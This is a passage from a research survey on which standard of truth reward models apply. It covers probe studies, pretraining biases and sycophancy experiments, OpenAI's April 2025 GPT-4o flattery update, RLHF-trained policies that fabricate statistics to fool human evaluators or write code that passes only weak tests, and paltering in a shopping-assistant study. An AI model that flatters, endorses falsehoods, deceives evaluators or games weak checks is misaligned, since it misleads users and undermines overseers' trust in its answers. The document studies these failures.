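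The two findings are compatible because Du and colleagues didn't test sycophancy. They asked directly whether a statement was true, so the answer had to depend on some information about truth. Post-training can leave the representation of plain facts almost unchanged while changing how that representation relates to agreeing with a user.

Neither team studied reward models, but many reward models start from chat models, so the results suggest how one could fail. A reward model that gave higher scores to answers further along the direction for ordinary factual truth would do well on a factual benchmark. But it might not penalise an answer that endorses a falsehood at the user's request, because that direction barely separates sycophantic answers from honest ones in the chat models the teams studied.

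Armstrong and colleagues report a similar split within factual questions. In two of the three small models they compared, the directions for correct answers on a science test, a biology test and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles. Their measure may exaggerate the separation, because Ying and colleagues found that the usual way of comparing directions is a poor predictor of how well a probe transfers. A version that ignores directions in which the activations hardly vary predicted transfer almost perfectly. Still, the science direction failed on TruthfulQA, so a probe that works on textbook facts may not work on popular misconceptions.

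### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model's initial activations come from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict large amounts of text, and some of its preferences may come from there too. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by having ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and the models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Of two small models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

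Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern for questions about the greatest or best thing. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive a word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suspect that the effect comes from word frequencies learned in pretraining, although human raters may also prefer familiar words, in which case their comparisons could have taught the models the same bias.

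A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the influence of pretraining directly by comparing how reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Reward models based on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those based on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based ones favoured the relationship words. The original language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any instruction training.

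The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never disappeared. With a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many comparisons.

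These words express values, and no fact determines whether love is greater than freedom. But Nikulkov's benchmark results suggest that reward models also inherit some of their ability to judge facts. The reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was much better at picking out accurate answers than the one based on Qwen3 8B. Both learned from the same comparisons, so the raters' choices can't explain the difference.

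Pretraining can affect which standard of truth a reward model applies, even if it doesn't favor one itself, because preference training tends to give similar scores to answers with similar internal representations. Suppose the true answers in the comparisons are usually also the familiar ones. If the base model separates familiar claims from unfamiliar ones more clearly than true from false, the reward model will probably score answers by consensus. If the base model separates true from false more clearly, the same labels could produce a reward model that scores answers by correspondence to the facts.

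What a reward model inherits from pretraining could make it more accurate than its raters, because the pretraining text contains corrections that few of them have read. It could also preserve a misconception that appears in the text more often than its correction. Better raters would fix this only if they produced enough comparisons between a true answer and a more familiar false one.

### Telling the four standards apart from the inside

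Probe results so far don't favor any of the four standards as a description of what reward models reward. They do make it likely that networks of this kind contain information about truth on plain factual questions, so a lack of information is a poor general explanation for why a reward model scores falsehoods highly. Mathematics and code may be exceptions. Researchers could test this for a particular reward model by training a probe on checked solutions.

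To find which standard a reward model applies, researchers would need separate directions for truth, popularity and persuasiveness, trained on answers that have some of these properties but not others. Popular misconceptions would separate truth from popularity, and invented references would separate persuasiveness from both. Testing for coherence would require longer answers, since a single claim has no other parts to agree or conflict with. Researchers could then move the model's activations along each direction and record the change in score. At the final layer they could calculate this change directly, because moving the activations by $\alpha v$ changes the score by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$.

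Even then, a direction that raised the score might do so because of some other property that accompanied truth in the probe's training data, such as careful wording. Pushing activations too far along the direction can also produce activations that no real answer would, and Nadaf's software includes a check for this. Researchers would therefore have to confirm the result on matched answers, changing whether a claim in the text is true and checking whether the score and the activations change together. This experiment would not settle the philosophical question of whether such a direction represents the world or only the way people write about it.

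## Experiments on agreement with the user's false beliefs

Experimenters who rewrite an answer to make it false usually change something else about it too. Sycophancy experiments can avoid this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing only what the user claims to believe. For example, a user who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon might add "I think the answer is yes", which doesn't change the correct answer. If adding that sentence raises the score of a false "yes" relative to a true "no", something other than the facts caused the change.

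The comparison needs some care, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between answers to the same prompt. An experimenter therefore has to compare leads:

$$\text{effect of the belief} = \big[r(\text{yes}) - r(\text{no})\big]_{\text{belief stated}} - \big[r(\text{yes}) - r(\text{no})\big]_{\text{neutral prompt}}$$

Correspondence predicts no effect. So does the crude version of consensus, since one more person's opinion hardly changes what most people think. Plausibility predicts a positive effect if the reward model has learned how answers look to the person who asked.

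Most published experiments on reward models use a simpler comparison. They take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, then score answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. The reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting answers. A positive gap shows that the reward model scores the false answers higher on average for that prompt, but it might have done the same if the user had not stated the belief.

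### Misconceptions of graded difficulty

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the founding study, from Anthropic, first examined what raters had preferred in 15,000 comparisons from one of the company's public datasets. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or more in agreement with the user. A regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

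No single feature had a large effect. With everything else equal, the strongest raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though assertiveness sometimes had a larger effect. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. GPT-4 judged whether answers agreed with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe counts as agreeing. Users are also often right, so if GPT-4's truthfulness labels missed some errors, agreement would help predict the choices of raters who cared only about truth.

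The second experiment dealt with beliefs that are definitely false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the chatbot Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction that explains why the user is wrong, and a convincing endorsement of the mistake.

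The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Both corrections deny the same falsehood, so the difference in their scores comes from the explanation. This is the same trade-off between truth and polish described earlier, in cases where the user is mistaken.

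The endorsements were unusually hard to outscore because, for each misconception, the researchers drew 4,096 of them and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, to imitate a very capable sycophant. The 45% figure also doesn't separate sycophancy from ignorance. The hardest misconceptions are by definition the ones that Claude 2 tended to judge true, and a reward model from the same developer may have favored them too, whatever the user said. The researchers could have separated the two by also testing a neutral version of each prompt.

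Crowdworkers without internet access compared the same endorsements with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so unless they happened to share one, they had no belief to defend by choosing the endorsement. Their errors are best explained by persuasive writing on subjects they didn't know.

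Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model with a short exchange before the prompt, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The reward model then picked truthful answers more often, although its weights were unchanged. The network must therefore already have contained at least some of the information about which answers were true, but that information didn't fully affect the score under the ordinary prompt.

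A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer would still have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, when none of the answers was truthful. The reward model therefore passed over an available truthful answer for roughly half of these misconceptions.

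Optimising against this reward model sometimes reduced agreement with the user's mistakes. In one test, an assistant comments on a famous poem that the user has credited to the wrong poet. The assistant repeated the mistake less often when the best of up to 32 ordinary answers was chosen, but more often after reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues did not determine why.

### Which way training pushes

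Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what decides the direction. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, as before. If $Z$ is the average weight, then

$$P^*(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g(y),\; e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)$$

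The covariance is positive when the reference policy's agreeing answers have a higher average weight than its correcting ones. Training increases agreement in this case only. If a share $p$ of the reference policy's answers agree, and the agreeing and correcting answers have average weights $m_1$ and $m_0$, the right-hand side becomes $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$.

Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.24 above every correction, and $1/\beta = 5$. Each agreeing answer then has 3.3 times the weight of a correction, and the trained policy agrees 59% of the time.

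Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a policy that almost always gives the correct answer, which protects it from this effect. The protection weakens as developers optimise harder. In the example above, agreement that starts at 1% rises only to about 3%, but with β at 0.05, as in open-instruct, the same formula gives 55%.

When optimisation is weak, the weights are almost linear in the scores, and the direction depends only on the mean reward gap:

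$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,r \mid \text{agree}\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,r \mid \text{correct}\,]$$

The change in agreement is then roughly $p(1-p)\,\Delta/\beta$. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 10% score 5. The agreeing answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimisation ($1/\beta = 0.2$) increases agreement. At $1/\beta = 1$, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and training reduces agreement. Similarly, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers could make strong optimisation increase agreement even when corrections have the higher mean.

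A similar theorem holds for best-of-N selection, except that only the ranking of the answers matters, because best-of-N keeps only the top one. The change in agreement is $N$ times the covariance between $g$ and $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores, so with the same reward model, one method can increase agreement while the other reduces it. This may partly explain the results on misattributed poems, although Anthropic's two experiments also differed in their prompts and starting models.

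### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The reward gap, $\Delta$, has to come from the raters' choices between an agreeing and a correcting answer. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs to get the raters' bias, $B$. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, score differences equal log-odds, so $\Delta = B$.

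$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the votes, because log-odds grow without limit as a vote becomes one-sided. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a typical agreeing answer to any correction, but one agreeing answer in ten is so crude that only 1% of raters prefer it. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes overall. The typical ones contribute 0.9 × 0.41 to the average log-odds and the crude ones 0.1 × (−4.60), so $B$ is about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement lower on average, even though most votes favor it.

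A policy trained on those scores can still learn to agree with the user's false beliefs more often, because it can drop the crude endorsements and keep the persuasive ones. If half of the reference policy's answers agree and $1/\beta = 5$, the trained policy agrees 87% of the time despite the negative gap.

Bias also predicts the gap less reliably when the raters' choices don't fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is at least $B$ minus an allowance for the reward model's average error on the mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of just over two percentage points is enough for the allowance to cancel a bias of 0.24, so the bound no longer guarantees a positive gap. In one of their constructed examples, with four answers, the bias is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

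### Sixty-four agreeing answers and sixty-four corrections

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have a positive gap. They used factual questions from the test set published by Sharma's team, in prompts that put pressure on the assistant. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. For example, after asking whether muscle can turn into fat, the user adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user doubts the assistant's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

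Agreement scored higher on average than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The three reward models gave similar results. A reward model indifferent between the two would favour agreement about half of the time, and one that scored responses by factual accuracy would almost never favour it when the user is wrong.

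The figure counts only the direction of the gap, so a prompt where agreement leads slightly counts as much as one where it leads by a wide margin. The instructions may also have changed more than whether the response agreed with the user. One told the model to justify the user's answer and never admit that it could be wrong, while the other told it to recheck carefully. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have preferred the more encouraging style, and they didn't control for length or sentiment.

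Some of the questions are also doubtful tests of truth. One of the three prompts that the researchers sampled at random to illustrate the scores asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of their templates, the user suggests the *correct* answer. If those prompts entered the count, some of the positive gaps reflect a preference for the truth. The study reports no gaps for neutral prompts, so the 30 to 40% includes falsehoods that the reward models would have favoured without the user's suggestion. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats sycophancy as dependent on how researchers construct the task.

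The follow-up test is more convincing. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the gap had favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. This prediction could have failed, even though a reward model that scores agreeing answers higher would be expected to select them. The gaps were measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write, and the theory allows a mean to mislead about the top of the range.

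The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This comparison covers only one pair of models, whose training the researchers didn't control.

### People who rate answers to their own questions

Raters might favour agreement because they like supportive answers, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because the answer matches what they believe themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, a setup they call author-coupled labelling.

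The choice of raters could change which answer scores higher. Suppose that 45% of people believe the Great Wall story, and that 80% of believers and 20% of everyone else prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Independent raters would then choose the agreeing answer 47% of the time, and it would score 0.12 below the correction. Users who have just written "I think you can see it" are all believers. If they rated the answers they receive, they would choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and it would score 1.39 above the correction.

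Using independent raters only removes the link between the person who asks the question and the person who rates the answers. If 60% of people believed the misconception, independent raters would still choose the answer that agrees with it 56% of the time, because most of them would believe it too. Independent labelling would therefore replace the asker's opinion with something closer to the majority's.

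None of the evidence tests the conjecture directly, since that would require both authors and strangers to rate the same answers. But several studies show that people like agreement in their own conversations. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher for quality and thought the models behind them less biased. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more, but felt they had learned less, than those whose chatbot argued. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had nearly the same effect as the agreeing one.

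In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, Lee (2026) reports on a larger Stanford study of 2,405 people, in which those who talked to a sycophantic AI trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. Both experiments mostly concern conduct and feelings, where there is often no plain fact for the chatbot to get wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with questions of fact. It used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that the user was being persecuted. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The paper also used invented prompts to test a reward model trained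 to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes scored the riskier answer higher and didn't reliably discourage this kind of behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI included users' ratings of their own conversations in the reward for an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

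The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

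This fits the conjecture about author-coupled labelling, because the people who gave the thumbs ratings had written the prompts. It also fits the finding that ordinary reward models favour correction on most prompts. If the primary signal scores correction half a point higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement a full point higher than correction, a weighted average favours agreement once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training even if neither signal changes.

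OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, though, and the company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that changes that looked harmless individually caused the problem in combination.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small group of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' response. The company has since said it will add such tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

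### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for developers who can't get rid of the bias in their comparisons. They require that training never make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the reference policy did. Among all the policies that meet this condition, exactly one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer on these prompts:

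$$r_{\text{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, g(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

In the example where every agreeing answer leads by 0.24, λ is 0.24, which exactly cancels the lead. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and the reward stays the same. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, the paper also derives a version with a single λ for all prompts that state a false belief.

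They haven't trained a policy this way, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The correction also doesn't remove sycophancy that is already in the reference policy. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier stages of training contribute to it.

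Shapira and colleagues see detecting agreement, which can be implicit, and stopping the policy from learning to fool the detector as the main practical difficulties. A harder problem is that the penalty should apply only when the user's belief is false, since applying it to every prompt would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. Someone has to find out which beliefs are false, and the reward model can't be relied on for that. The correction therefore depends on a standard of correspondence to the facts that comes from outside the reward model.

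### Flattery or misplaced trust

The argument that a truth-tracking score should ignore the user's belief is incomplete, because a user's stated opinion adds evidence even though it doesn't change the facts. People learn most of what they know from others, so a judge who is unsure of an answer has some reason to move toward a view that somebody holds.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested recent chat models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families on questions they had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. Telling the models that only a private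 grader, rather than the user, would see the answer made little difference.

If the model's behavior depended only on what would please the user, it should have been different. But an unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so evidence isn't the only factor either. The prompts for both audiences also included a statement that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

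Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to accept suggestions from credible sources. On a mix of questions that the models had initially answered correctly or incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered the adoption of suggestions from both users and credible sources.

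These results are about policies, but the same design would work on a reward model. An experimenter could attribute one false claim to the user, to a stranger and to a textbook, and measure how much each attribution increases the agreeing answer's score margin over the disagreeing one. If the textbook increases it most, the reward model is treating claims as evidence and giving the user's too much weight. If the user increases it most, the score depends on whether the answer pleases the user.

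### Agreement with one person

Suppose two users ask whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and one believes it is while the other believes it isn't. A fully sycophantic reward model scores "yes" higher for the first user and "no" higher for the second. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that raters' bias can likewise be positive for opposite stances on the same topic. No version of the consensus theory allows the right answer to change in this way, because the group whose agreement counts, whether the public, astronomers or Peirce's eventual investigators, is the same whichever user asks.

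Coherence doesn't fit these results well either, because coherentists test a claim against a whole system of beliefs. An agreeing answer is consistent with what the user has just said, but that is a single remark, which the user may have followed with "but I'm really not sure", and much of what the same user believes about distance and eyesight counts against it.

Of the four standards, plausibility to the individual reader comes closest to fitting the evidence. An answer that confirms what a reader already thinks will usually seem true to that reader. But plausibility accounts for only part of the evidence, because people can enjoy support without being convinced by it. Raters could distinguish enjoyment from belief by marking which answer they think is true as well as which they prefer. When they prefer an agreeing answer that they marked as false, the comparison trains the reward model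 to score answers by approval, which isn't one of the four standards.

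## How truthful models become when trained against a preference reward

Reinforcement learning makes a policy give high-scoring answers more often, so comparing the policy before and after training is another way to find out what the reward favours. If the policy gets more answers right, the reward probably favours correct answers or something that usually accompanies them. If people accept more of its answers but it gets no more of them right, the reward probably favours whatever persuades people. The comparison can also reveal favoured features that no experimenter thought to test.

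### Working back from the policy to the reward

The calculation used for agreeing and correcting answers also applies to true and false ones. Under a KL penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a true answer by the ratio of the average weight of true answers to the average weight of false ones. If true answers rise from 50% to 60%, the multiplier is 1.5, so the reward favoured true answers on balance. If they fall to 40%, the multiplier is about 0.67, so the reward favoured false ones.

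Published comparisons often involve more than one change, though. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which can make a model more or less truthful before they use a reward model. They may also combine a preference reward with others, such as users' thumbs ratings or programs that check the work. If a training run is short or the KL penalty is strong, the policy may barely change, so unchanged accuracy would be weak evidence about the reward.

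A model can become more accurate only if it has some way of finding the right answer. Training against even a perfect answer key couldn't teach it to answer new questions about documents it can't see. The ideal experiment would therefore give a fine-tuned model the information it needs and train copies of it against different rewards, including one based on an answer key.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

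Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to this design in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. A policy built on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the policy separately against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

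The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program earned the reward by passing its problem's two easiest tests, rather than being scored by a learned model. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

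The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in answers people accepted | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
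|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Acceptance rose by 24.1 points with the first reading reward and by 18.3 in programming. After training against the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than chance. The evaluators weren't making less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

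If the rewards had tracked correspondence with the facts, the policies should have become more accurate, provided they had the necessary information. Wen and colleagues found what we would expect if the rewards tracked plausibility. Consensus hardly applies, because there is no popular opinion about the plot of a little-known story.

Greater coherence explains part of the change. Before training, an argument might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, and evaluators noticed. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. But the trained policy also invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. An invented quotation can be consistent with the rest of the argument and still contradict the passage.

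The programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. One wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the problem's own tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easier to find.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the policies on actual correctness and collected judgements on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, while people's acceptance of the answers rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the increase in persuasive errors.

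### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code behind the reading experiment and found that the policy had seen no more than the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not. During policy training, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could not compare the argument with the passage.

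When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, as in the original study. About 98% of the answers were the same letter, whatever the question. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and prompts but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. The full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or the prompts were enough to stop the decline.

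The repaired experiment isn't a pure test of learned preferences either. Its prompt instructed the reward model to judge whether the argument was correct, and described markers showing which quotations matched the story word for word. These aids are sensible, but an ordinary reward model scoring a chatbot's answer doesn't usually have them.

In a response published with the critique, Wen's team said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check long documents. They also argued that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentioned neither choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had a tool for verifying quotations.

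The critics have the better case on what the study can establish. It presented its setup as standard RLHF, but most developers would consider it a bug if a policy had to answer questions about text it couldn't see. The experiment is still informative about a reward that can't check facts. In the Great Wall example, such a reward corresponds to a group of raters who never check, so they prefer a true answer only if it is also the more convincing one. Many chatbot answers contain claims that a reward model has no document to check against, so the situation isn't far-fetched.

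Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluations, so their replication doesn't test the most striking result. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. In that experiment, the length limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming reward was based on two tests, so the result shows how a policy can exploit lax checking, but not what reward models learn from comparisons.

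### Measuring indifference to truth

The policy in the reading experiment usually couldn't determine the right answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes cases where the answer was in the policy's prompt. The paper borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced without regard to whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

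Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with the probability it gives when asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question. Let $p$ be that probability, which they call the model's belief, and let $y$ be 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

where $r_{pb}$ is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation when one of the two variables takes only two values. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the exact reverse, the correlation is –1 and the index is again 0, as it should be for a consistent liar. If it claims that the first and third are true, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

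The index doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that repeats the Great Wall story and gives it a high probability when asked directly scores as well on that question as a model that answers correctly.

Liang and colleagues tested models acting as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The assistant is told privately that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or nothing definite either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the user that the product had the feature. The last column is calculated from the other two.

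| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 |

Training made the claim more likely in every row, and increased its odds more when it was false than when it was true. A reward that tracked the facts would have lowered the odds in the last row. If we count an answer as correct when it matches the assistant's information, including when it admits that the feature is unknown, accuracy across the three equally large groups fell from about 71% to 44%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

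The models' multiple-choice answers changed less than their claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the models less committed to reporting the truth, more than it confused them about what was true. The probe studies raised the same possibility for reward models.

The policy's ignorance can't explain the result, at least in the last row, because its prompt stated that the feature was missing. But the user couldn't check the claim before judging the conversation, and the study deliberately rewarded immediate satisfaction. That reward is therefore more like the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update than comparisons by trained raters with access to sources. It may also have favoured good news because users enjoyed it, in which case it measured approval rather than plausibility.

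Some of the misleading answers contained no false statements. Liang and colleagues counted "paltering", which means misleading with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its risks. Paltering became much more common in the shopping task after RLHF, and its estimated harm nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well the purchase served the user. A reward that checked each sentence for correspondence could miss paltering, just as it could miss the omission in the elaborate answer about the Great Wall.

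The effects were smaller outside the shopping setting. On a benchmark of 2,400 conversations with various assistants, paltering, vague qualifiers, empty rhetoric and unsupported claims each rose by about 8 to 10%. A language model assigned those labels, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The shopping results on true and false claims are more reliable because the product information determines the correct label.

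### Lower accuracy on TruthfulQA

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness after each stage of training, so their results can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and one 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They first fine-tuned all four on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, then trained copies with either reinforcement learning against a reward model or DPO.

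The test was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with four or five options each. Accuracy fell by 25%, averaged over the models and both methods. This is apparently a relative fall, such as one from 40% to 30%, since Li and colleagues elsewhere describe the decrease as slight.

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall in truthfulness. At that stage the models only imitated text and received no reward scores, so most of the fall can't be evidence of what a reward model favours. The preferred answers came from another language model, so imitating them meant copying any misconceptions in them.

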